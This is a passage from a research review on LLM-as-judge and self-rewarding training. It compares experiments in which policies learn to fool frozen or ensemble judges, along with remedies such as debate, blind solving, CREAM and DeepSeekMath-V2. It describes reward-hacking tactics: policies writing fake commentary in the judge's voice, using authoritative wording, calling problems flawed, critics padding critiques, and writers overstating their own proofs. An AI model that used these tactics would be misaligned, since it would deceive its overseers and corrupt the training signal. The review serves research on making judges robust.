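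For the smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, $A$ is 0.844 and $q$ is 0.33, which gives a lead of 2.40. For the larger policy and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the lead is 1.49. The larger lead did not give the first judge more protection, since $h$ reached 0.5 after about 26 steps in the first pairing and about 90 in the second, and ended twice as high in the first.

A second such comparison gave the same result. These results count against the lead as the main explanation, but Wang planned the comparisons as descriptive, not as formal tests.

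Across all 12 pairings, the correlation between the lead and $h$ was weaker, at −0.30. But the lead is hard to distinguish from the judge's skill with only two policies, because it is a function of that skill minus one constant for each policy. Wang concludes that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two formally.

One pairing tested a judge smaller than its policy. The judge, Qwen3 0.6B, solved 58.5% of the test problems, close to the larger policy's 61%, so it was hardly weaker at the task. The policy fooled it about as quickly, and to about the same extent, as it fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge. This is no evidence that a smaller judge is worse, but $h$ was already so close to 1 with the larger judge that there was almost no room for a difference.

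A judge's initial skill doesn't fully predict how well it resists hacking. Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 3B were almost equally skilled at judging this policy's answers at first, scoring 0.702 and 0.697, but the policy fooled the Qwen3 judge sooner and to a greater extent. Initial skill is measured on answers from before training, so it can't show how a judge will handle the new kinds of answer that training produces.

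Wang tried to find a better predictor of how deeply the policy would fool a judge. Wang compared eight candidates on the first eight pairings and chose the best one before testing it on three new judges. It ranked two of the three pairs of judges correctly, while the simple skill measure ranked all three correctly. A random ranking would get all three right one time in six, so this is weak evidence for either predictor.

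The judges in this study had no chance to reason and were not trained as judges. The tests covered one kind of problem, with two to four runs per pairing. Wang cites evidence that policies also exploit more accurate maths verifiers, especially ones fine-tuned for the task, so greater skill may not protect every kind of judge from being exploited. Wang reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript, while Wang checked the figures and read the answer samples.

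### When the policy overtakes its judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a more capable policy and a judge that could reason before deciding. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition maths against a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution, and the reward was the share in the solution's favour.

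Here, training on the judge's reward initially raised accuracy on held-out problems, to a peak of 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for a policy trained on correct answers. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. A developer without correct answers would see only the rising reward and wouldn't know when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient. If the judge accepts $T_p$ correct and $F_p$ wrong answers, and rejects $T_n$ wrong and $F_n$ correct ones, the coefficient is

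$$\text{MCC}=\frac{T_pT_n-F_pF_n}{\sqrt{(T_p+F_p)(T_p+F_n)(T_n+F_p)(T_n+F_n)}}$$

The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are correct. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.61. If the policy later learns to write answers such that the judge accepts 69 of the correct ones and 24 of the wrong ones, the pass rate rises from 72% to 93% but the coefficient falls to 0.33. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily although the judge's weights never changed.

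The policy's methods were cruder than those in Wang's runs. It learned to insert commentary in the judge's voice, as if the judge had already reached a verdict. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language and sometimes declared the problem flawed. Over the same period, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

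Some of these tactics work on almost any question, which may explain why the exploitation carried over to new problems. Rewards on training and held-out problems differed much less with the judge than with correct-answer rewards. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary less from question to question than mathematical skills do. Yue and Vance's results with short factual answers, described earlier, suggested the opposite.

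When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, the policy exploited it faster. This supports a link between weakness and hacking, but the experiment only compared a weak judge with a weaker one and didn't test a judge stronger than the policy. The judge's skill alone could also explain the result. Wang's results show that hacking can occur even when the judge isn't weaker than the policy, since the 7-billion-parameter judges also came to accept more wrong answers.

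In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton go further and hypothesize that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. No experiment with a few judges can establish this, but the hypothesis is a reason not to treat a larger frozen judge as a permanent solution.

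They propose adding a debate, in which a critic argues that the solution is wrong before the judge decides. If the solution's reward is $r$, the critic's is $1-r$. The policy writes both the solution and the criticism, with the same weights but different prompts. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, which closes 45% of the gap to correct-answer training, and then held roughly steady. Preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than runs with no critic.

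This result shows that more separation does not always help. The judge stayed frozen in every run, and the successful critic shared its weights with the policy and changed along with it. However, the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solutions, so slower training may explain some of the stability.

The critic could exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, the critic wrote long critiques that won on almost every problem. Even with the limit, some critiques relied on bold type, capital letters and trivial objections to the wording of the problem.

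### Judges from other families

A judge from another family might reject mistakes that the policy's own family tends to accept. To test this, Zhou had several judges grade the wrong answers that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy gave before and after a round of training on its own verdicts. The table shows the share that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
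| Qwen3 4B, the policy's own judge | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Every judge accepted the new mistakes more often than the old ones, though only one of these judges had supplied the reward. Llama was the most resistant, with an $h$ of 0.17 on Wang's measure, compared with 0.73 for the policy's own judge. Gemma's $h$ was 0.65, so belonging to a different model family was not enough to protect it.

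Mistakes learned from one judge do not always fool another. When Wang showed Llama 3.2 3B the answers that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, they had almost no effect on it. Answers that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges had more effect, with $h$ between 0.07 and 0.36. One explanation is that the smallest judge accepted almost any wrong answer, so the policy did not have to learn mistakes that would fool a more careful judge.

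These tests used the other judges only to check answers after training. When Zhou trained a Qwen policy directly on a Llama judge's verdicts, the final gap between the pass rate and accuracy was 40 points, give or take nine. This was smaller than the 61-point gap for the 4-billion-parameter policy with its own judge on the same number of test questions.

But the Llama judge was probably stricter from the start. Before training, it accepted 48% of that policy's wrong answers and about 75% of the correct ones. At the policy's initial accuracy of 30.5% on the 128 questions, those rates imply a starting gap of about 26 points, compared with about 44 for the policy's own judge. Training would then have added around 14 points with Llama and 17 with the self-judge, a difference well within the variation between runs. This estimate is rough because the rates come from a different set of questions,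 but it suggests that switching to a judge from another model family mostly lowered the starting gap.

### Can several judges protect each other?

If three judges made unrelated errors, requiring all of them to accept an answer would filter out many mistakes. Before training, Zhou's three judges accepted 65%, 48% and 76% of wrong answers. All three accepted the same wrong answer 44% of the time, compared with about 24% if their errors had been unrelated.

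Zhou explains this with a model in which every judge responds to the same signal, $s$, which represents how plausible an answer looks. If judge $i$ accepts a wrong answer with probability $q_i(s)$, and that probability never falls as plausibility rises, then

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[q_1(s)\,q_2(s)\,q_3(s)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_s[q_1(s)]\;\mathbb{E}_s[q_2(s)]\;\mathbb{E}_s[q_3(s)]$$

The left side is the share of wrong answers that all three judges accept, and the right side is the share expected if their errors were unrelated.

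Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 80% of those but only 20% of the rest. Each judge accepts half of the wrong answers overall. If their errors were independent, 12.5% of the wrong answers would get past all three, but the share here is 26%, the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³. If training then makes every wrong answer look plausible, the share rises to 51%.

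Zhou also proves that no rule for combining the verdicts avoids the problem, as long as an extra acceptance never counts against an answer. Majority and unanimous votes both meet that condition. The proof assumes that plausibility drives every judge's verdict, so it doesn't cover a panel in which one judge checks the answer by a different method.

Training against the panel made its verdicts less reliable. Zhou rewarded answers only when all three families accepted them, and the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge not used in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%.

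When the policy's own judge supplied the reward, the same 14-billion-parameter judge had gone from 57% to 77%. So answers that satisfied three judges seem to have been more persuasive to a fourth. The two figures come from test sets of different sizes. The fourth judge also belongs to the same family as one of the three, so a judge unrelated to all three might have been harder to persuade.

The pattern also appears in the other direction. In two of Zhou's runs in which a Gemma policy inflated the scores of its own Gemma judge, the share of wrong answers that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted rose from 35% to more than 60%. In a run without inflated scores, that share stayed at about 31%.

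Judges can share errors on programming tasks even without training. Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B all accepted the same 16% of the smallest model's wrong programs, 2.4 times the share expected if their errors were unrelated. The best of the three accepted 26% on its own, so requiring all three to agree helped, but much less than it would have if their errors were unrelated.

### A separate reward model

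*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* includes a test of a different kind of separate judge. Starling-RM-34B, a reward model with about four times as many parameters as the policy, replaced the self-judge and chose the preference pairs for the first round.

In the Starling trial, the policy's length-controlled win rate fell from 25.5% to 24.6%. When the policy judged its own answers, the rate rose to 26.9% without judge training and 27.9% with it. The 26.9% result is the fairer comparison because the Starling trial changed only how the researchers chose pairs of answers.

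The researchers suggest that Starling preferred long answers. If so, the larger model's capacity didn't help, because the policy learned a bias toward length that the length-controlled measure corrects for. They did not report the raw win rate or answer lengths, which would have helped to test this. The difference is also small and comes from one round, so it shows only that an external reward model isn't automatically better.

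Another external reward model did much better in a similar set-up. The researchers compare meta-rewarding with SPPO, which started from the same Llama 3 model and used a reward model trained on a large set of human and GPT-4 preferences. SPPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 38.8%, compared with 39.4% for meta-rewarding. The training methods also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward model.

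Neither trial was designed to detect hacking, since the researchers did not report how the external model's scores changed as the policy trained. The trials show that the quality of a separate judge's preferences matters, but not how long a policy would take to exploit them.

### Separate contexts with the same weights

A developer can also separate the policy from the judge by giving them different information, as Pan and colleagues did in the essay experiment described earlier.

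The experiment started with 23 essays written by people. In each round, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and wrote feedback for the author. The author and the judge each saw either one or three earlier rounds, which gave four combinations and 92 sequences of essays per model.

Twenty-three people with a background in the humanities supplied the human ratings. Three of them scored each essay with the same rubric the model used. No rater saw two versions of an essay from the same sequence, so raters couldn't reward a version merely for being a revision.

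GPT-3.5's scores differed clearly from the human ratings only when both roles saw the same number of earlier rounds, and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. The amount of text alone doesn't explain the effect, because in the other settings one role saw more history than either did when both saw a single round.

The researchers suspect that a shared history leads the author and judge to misread the rubric in the same way. The ratings for separate parts of the rubric partly fit this idea. Human raters agreed with GPT-3.5 that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but they saw the essays' depth, detail and style level off or get worse.

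A simpler explanation is that a judge that can see its earlier feedback expects the next version to be better. That would explain the inflated scores in the shared settings, but not the smaller gap when the judge saw three rounds and the author saw one. With only 23 essays in each setting, though, the lack of a significant gap doesn't prove there was none.

The second GPT-3.5 judge, which saw each essay without the history, is the most relevant to self-rewarding training. Its scores stayed close to the human ratings, so shared weights alone were not enough to inflate scores here. But this judge's scores never guided the revisions, so the author could not adapt to its errors the way a policy does in training.

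GPT-4's scores were also too high in the middle rounds, but the human ratings later rose as well, and the gap narrowed. The improvement could come from a better judge, a better author or both, because the researchers always changed the model in both roles at once. Pairing GPT-4 as judge with GPT-3.5 as author, and the reverse, would have shown how much each contributed.

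## What else keeps the judge's score tied to quality?

The most effective remedy so far is to make the judge work out its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. In Zhou's maths experiments, this cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. The method only works if the judge can solve the problem and a program can match the answer, so it doesn't suit open-ended writing. Other remedies cover more kinds of task, but their benefits are smaller or less certain.

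### Judges that answer first

Zhou tried three ways to make a 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge rely less on the answer it was grading, without giving it a reference solution. The table shows how many wrong answers the judge accepted with each method, after the policy had trained on an ordinary judge's verdicts.

| Method | What the judge does | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute | Sees the answer, is told to solve the problem itself and reject if uncertain, then gives a score | 71.9% |
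| Answer first | Sees the answer but must write its own result before comparing the two | 1.2% |
| Blind solving | Sees only the problem and writes its own result | 1.0% |

In answer-first judging and blind solving, the policy's answer passes only if it matches the judge's own answer. Blind solving also accepted 97% of correct answers, so it wasn't simply rejecting most answers. A Llama judge also improved when it answered first, accepting only 3.5% of wrong answers.

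Zhou concludes that a visible answer anchors the judge, and that having the judge write its own answer first prevents this. But the answer-first judge probably also reasoned more. It wrote the correct result 97% of the time, which a model of this size could hardly do without working through the problem. A fairer comparison would give an ordinary judge the same room to reason without making it write an answer first.

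### The limit on accepted errors

A judge that accepts only matching answers can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake. Let $c$ be the policy's final answer, $s$ the judge's and $g$ the correct one. The false-positive rate is then

$$f=P(s=c\mid c\neq g)\;\le\;P(s\neq g\mid c\neq g)$$

The right-hand side is the judge's error rate on the problems the policy got wrong. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the test problems when it could reason, so Zhou puts the limit at 7%. The policy got about 79% of the problems wrong, so even if all the judge's mistakes fell on those problems, the limit would be only 9%. The measured rate was lower because two wrong solutions often end in different numbers.

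The limit can also be used to check whether a judge is solving the problems itself. The recompute judge accepted wrong answers at ten times the limit, so it can't have been solving the problems independently and comparing results. Zhou calculates from the excess, $\Delta$ = 0.719 − 0.07, that at least $2\Delta^2$ = 0.84 nats (1.2 bits) of information must have passed from the policy's answer into the judge's own solution. This calculation assumes that the judge formed a solution at all, but it may have ignored the instruction to do so.

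### Blind solving as the training reward

Zhou then repeated the training loop with blind solving as the reward. Over three runs of two rounds each, blind solving accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

The method also worked when Gemma 3 12B was the policy and a Qwen model was the blind solver. In all three runs, the number of answers that passed stayed within one of the number that were correct. Two runs from the same random seeds had produced inflated scores when Gemma judged its own answers.

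However, neither policy became clearly more accurate. Gemma's accuracy began at 24% and ended between 21% and 26%. Even rewarding correct answers had barely helped the Qwen policy in this set-up, so the experiments show that blind solving can prevent inflated scores, but not that it can improve a policy.

### When the policy and judge make the same mistakes

Zhou's judge had a large advantage because it could reason and the policy could not. In ordinary training, both would normally reason. Suppose the same model plays both roles and solves 930 of 1,000 problems in each. If the two roles fail on different problems, the judge rejects all 70 of the policy's wrong answers. If they fail on the same 70, the judge accepts every wrong answer that matches its own, which could be all 70. It also rejects any correct answer the policy later finds to those problems.

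When the judge and policy are equally able, blind solving is little more than a vote between two attempts by one model. If training also changes the judge, both could end up giving the same answer to every problem, as happened in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment with majority voting. Two rounds of DPO are too few to test whether this would happen. Freezing the blind solver should prevent it, as fixing the votes in advance did in that experiment.

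Programming is harder to judge this way because two correct programs can look quite different. Zhou had the judge sketch its own algorithm before assessing a program, then choose among 16 programs written by Qwen3 1.7B. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, sketching first reduced the gap between its score and the unit-test results from 38 to 23 points. A 14-billion-parameter judge also had a gap of 23 points.

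For the 1.7-billion-parameter model judging its own programs, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points. Most of its solutions were wrong, so they didn't help it much in spotting mistakes. Results were similar when the judges had to write complete, runnable programs instead of sketches.

Open-ended writing has no single correct answer to compare a response with. Zhou suggests that future judges could commit to a rubric or a set of tests before seeing the response. That would stop the response from influencing the criteria. But a judge would still have to decide whether the response met a rubric, and the policy could learn to influence that decision.

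### Learning less from uncertain preferences

*CREAM* keeps the ordinary self-rewarding loop but trains less strongly on its preferences when successive versions of the model disagree. It has the current model and the previous round's model rank the same answers to each prompt. Five answers form ten pairs. If the two models order seven pairs the same way and three differently, a standard measure of agreement called Kendall's tau is

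$$\tau=\frac{7-3}{10}=0.4,\qquad C=\frac{\tau+1}{2}=0.7$$

So $C$ is the share of pairs on which the rankings agree. The algorithm averages it over all the prompts and uses it to combine two DPO losses, one with the preference as the model gave it and one with the preference reversed:

$$\mathcal{L}=C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)+(1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)$$

In ordinary DPO, making the winner more probable relative to the loser always lowers the loss. The combined loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l))=C$, and increasing the difference $\Delta_w-\Delta_l$ beyond that point raises it. If $C$ is 0.7 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the ideal difference is about 8.5. If $C$ is 0.5, the ideal difference is zero, and if $C$ is below 0.5, it is negative, which favours the original loser.

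The table shows average accuracy on five tests of science, common sense and maths after two rounds, in percent. A program checked the answers.

| Method | Llama 3 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 80.2 | 49.4 |
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 80.7 | 40.1 |
| Penalty for separating winners and losers too far | 81.8 | 48.1 |
| Weight $C$ chosen by hand | 81.3 | 50.0 |
| *CREAM* | 83.4 | 50.5 |
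| External reward model | 82.1 | 59.4 |

For Llama 2, *CREAM* mostly prevented damage. It finished ten points above ordinary self-rewarding but only about one point above where it started. The simpler penalty also prevented most of the damage, so much of the benefit seems to come from giving poor preferences less weight. Llama 3 gained more, and *CREAM* finished ahead of the run with an external reward model, although that run had reached 83.1% a round earlier.

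Because the method averages $C$ over all prompts, it gives clear and doubtful preferences the same weight in a given round, even though it aims to avoid learning from doubtful ones.

Agreement between rounds is also a poor guide to accuracy. By the last comparison, the two models agreed on 92% of pairs, but the rankings were correct at most 70% of the time. Two models that both prefer longer answers would agree because they share that bias. *CREAM* can therefore reduce the effect of unstable preferences, but a stable bias towards length needs a separate correction, such as the meta-rewarding rule that chooses shorter winners.

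### Agreement between two signals in one model

A model trained with DPO can rank answers through its written judgments or, as DICE does, by how much more probable training has made each one. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral 7B with an ordinary self-rewarding loop and found that the two rankings disagreed on about half of all pairs. Over three rounds, disagreement on new pairs rose slightly, from 49.5% to 52.5%.

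Unrelated signals would disagree about that often. If two signals are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on 48% of pairs, are both right on 36% and are both wrong on 16%. Keeping only the pairs on which they agree would raise the share of correct labels from 60% to 69%. If the signals made the same errors, filtering would not help.

The method uses only pairs on which its two signals agree for DPO. It also trains the signals to agree, which may remove the independence that makes their agreement informative. One signal could learn the other's mistakes, and the loss would still fall. To limit some known biases, the method averages verdicts over two judging prompts and both orders of the answers, and subtracts a penalty for length.

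The paper reports a 14% improvement in the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after three rounds. GPT-4 judged those comparisons, so the improvement could reflect a style preference that it shares with the trained model.

Wang and colleagues tried instead to counter the shrinking gap between winning and losing answers described earlier. Their full method takes losing answers from an earlier model and winning answers from a later one, and they found that the earlier model's answers mattered more. But a wider score gap doesn't make the judge's preferences correct, and the researchers measured the effect of each part with chat benchmarks scored by language models.

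### Adding checks that the judge can't influence

*Qwen-AgentWorld* combines a judge's score with a program's result, so an output can't raise the program's part of the reward by being persuasive. How much this helps depends on the weight given to the program's result.

If the nine-to-one ratio described earlier is a weighted sum, a wrong prediction can still outscore a correct one when the judge rates it more than 0.56 points higher on its five-point scale. If both verdicts use the same 25-point scale, the program's verdict would always determine which prediction scores higher only if its weight were above 44%.

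Multiplying the two scores instead would give the check more influence, because a wrong prediction would get no reward, however highly the judge scored it. But a correct prediction would also lose its whole reward if the check mistakenly rejected it, so multiplying suits checks that are rarely wrong.

Mixed rewards guard against reward hacking only on prompts that the program can check. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so a check on one prompt can't directly correct the judge's ranking on another. The policy could learn to be accurate when a program checks its work but still learn to persuade the judge on other prompts. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports better simulation overall, but its model also went through two earlier training stages, so the results don't isolate the effect of the mixed reward.

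### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built a training loop for mathematical proofs that ties its judge to human experts' scores. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, experts scored model-written proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if fundamentally flawed. The researchers then trained the judge, which they call a verifier, to predict those scores and list each proof's faults.

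The verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while reporting faults that didn't exist. Experts therefore rated the verifier's reports, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier on these ratings to check whether the reported faults were real. Adding the meta-verifier's score to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the reports from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in scoring proofs. The meta-verifier produced those quality scores, so they aren't independent evidence that the reports improved.

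The proof writer also had to assess its own work. When the researchers simply asked it to write and check a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded it for both the proof and an accurate self-assessment:

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the writer's own score and $m$ is the meta-verification score for the self-assessment. A response in the wrong format gets a reward of 0. The table shows the reward when $m$ is 1.

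| Verifier's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A writer that claims success for a flawed proof therefore loses 0.24, whereas in Africa and Ting's Selfgrade condition it would have earned full reward. The formula also avoids the incentive to fail on purpose that Tan and colleagues describe. Writing a deliberately bad proof and admitting it earns 0.24, while making a real attempt and giving it a score of 0 earns at least that much, and 0.76 if the proof is correct.

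The writer could still learn to exploit the verifier, so the researchers kept retraining the verifier on the writer's new proofs. To label a proof automatically, they run the verifier on it many times and test each report of a fault with several meta-verification checks. A proof gets full marks only if no reported fault survives these checks. If enough of the reports with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score. Otherwise the researchers discard it or send it to an expert. This process replaced human labelling in the last two rounds, and the researchers say its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

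Experts graded the final model's best proofs from recent contests. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. These results show that a loop built around a language-model judge can produce proofs that convince experts. But the proofs came from an extensive search, which began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 checks of each. The results also don't isolate the effect of rewarding honest self-assessment.

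The more direct evidence for self-assessment has no outside check, because the researchers' own verifier supplied the scores. When the writer could revise its proofs for as long as it found faults, scores rose with the number of revisions. The proofs that the writer rated highest also scored well above its average.

### Replacing the judge with hints

Huang and colleagues' G-Zero method removes the judge from training. One model, the Proposer, writes a question and a hint. Another, the Generator, answers once without the hint and once with it. DPO then trains the Generator to prefer the answer it wrote with the hint, so that it can eventually write such answers without a hint.

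The Proposer earns more reward when its hint makes the Generator's original answer less probable. For an answer $a$ with $T$ tokens, the shift is

$$\delta=\frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{\pi_G(a\mid q)}{\pi_G(a\mid q,h)}$$

where $q$ is the question, $h$ the hint and $\pi_G$ the Generator. If the hint cuts the probability of every token from 50% to 40%, $\delta$ is 0.22. Dividing by $T$ stops the Proposer from earning more just by provoking longer answers.

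This signal doesn't depend on a judge that could be fooled, but it measures change rather than improvement. A misleading hint, or one that asks for a different format, could also produce a large $\delta$. Huang and colleagues penalize long hints and repeated questions to stop the Proposer from exploiting the reward. They also train the Generator only on the half of the pairs with the lowest $\delta$, partly because hints with a larger effect may give away the answer.

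The method's mathematical guarantee depends on the hinted answers usually being better, and its error term grows with the number of wrongly ordered pairs. The method therefore still needs accurate preferences, and it relies on hints to supply them.

The table shows the results after two rounds, in percent. IFEval uses programs to check whether a response follows instructions such as a length limit. Each IFEval figure is the average of four versions of the score.

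| Measure | Qwen3 8B before | Qwen3 8B after | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10.4 | 11.2 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 12.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| IFEval | 52.8 | 54.0 | 67.2 | 68.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 8.9 | 8.5 | 24.1 | 27.9 |

Most of the gains are small. Even the largest, on AIME 2025, is only about one and a half more problems solved out of 30, averaged over 32 attempts. On open-ended chat, which the method is meant for, one model improved and the other got slightly worse, as judged by a larger Qwen model.

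### Training the judge on pairs with a known order

*J-Zero* keeps a judge but tries not to train it on its own opinions. A Challenger writes difficult tasks, a Solver answers them, and the judge's scores train both. The judge then learns from pairs whose order depends on how the system produced the answers:

- The Solver's answer should beat the Challenger's, because only the Solver trains to answer well.
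- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of a task should beat the Solver's direct answer.

Neither assumption is always true. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in each pair. The Solver's answer won 88% of comparisons at first, but about 66% later, as the tasks became harder. The assembled answer won 21% in the first round, so most of those labels were probably wrong. It passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%.

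The system still improved through ten rounds. The table compares it with a version whose judge stayed frozen, both with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy. The first column of scores averages maths, reasoning and instruction-following tests that programs can check, and the second averages writing and chat tests that language models judge.

| Version | Checkable tests | Writing and chat |
|---|---|---|
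| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Retrained judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The run with a frozen judge achieved most of the improvement on checkable tests, though it levelled off after about three rounds. Retraining the judge added 1.7 points on those tests and 4.4 on writing and chat. Some of the larger gain may reflect a style that language models rate highly. For example, assembled answers are probably longer, so the way the pairs are made could train the judge to score longer answers higher.

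The judge here was also a separate reward model, already trained on a large outside collection of preferences. *J-Zero* is therefore evidence for retraining a good judge, but weaker evidence on whether a policy could safely judge itself. Its researchers also ran G-Zero, a rival method, which peaked after two rounds and then declined, but they may not have tuned it as carefully as their own.

### Who measured the improvement?

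Some remedies have support from answer keys, programs or experts, while the evidence for others comes mainly from language models.

| Remedy | Independent measure | Language model as evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Answering first or blind solving | Answer keys and unit tests | None |
| *CREAM* | Answer keys | GPT-4o, in direct comparisons with other methods |
| Training on agreed preferences | None for the reported gain | GPT-4 |
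| Answers from earlier and later models | None for the effect of each part | Judges of chat benchmarks |
| Mixed rewards in *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Programs, for some abilities | A judge that sees the real software's output |
| *DeepSeekMath-V2* | Experts, for the final proofs | Its own verifier, for single attempts and revisions |
| G-Zero | Answer keys and programs | A larger Qwen model, for chat |
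| *J-Zero* | Answer keys and programs | Language models, for writing and chat |

Most of these measures show whether the policy improved, not whether the training reward stayed accurate. Zhou and *CREAM* also compared the reward with correct answers as training went on, and only Zhou's blind-solving reward stayed close to them.
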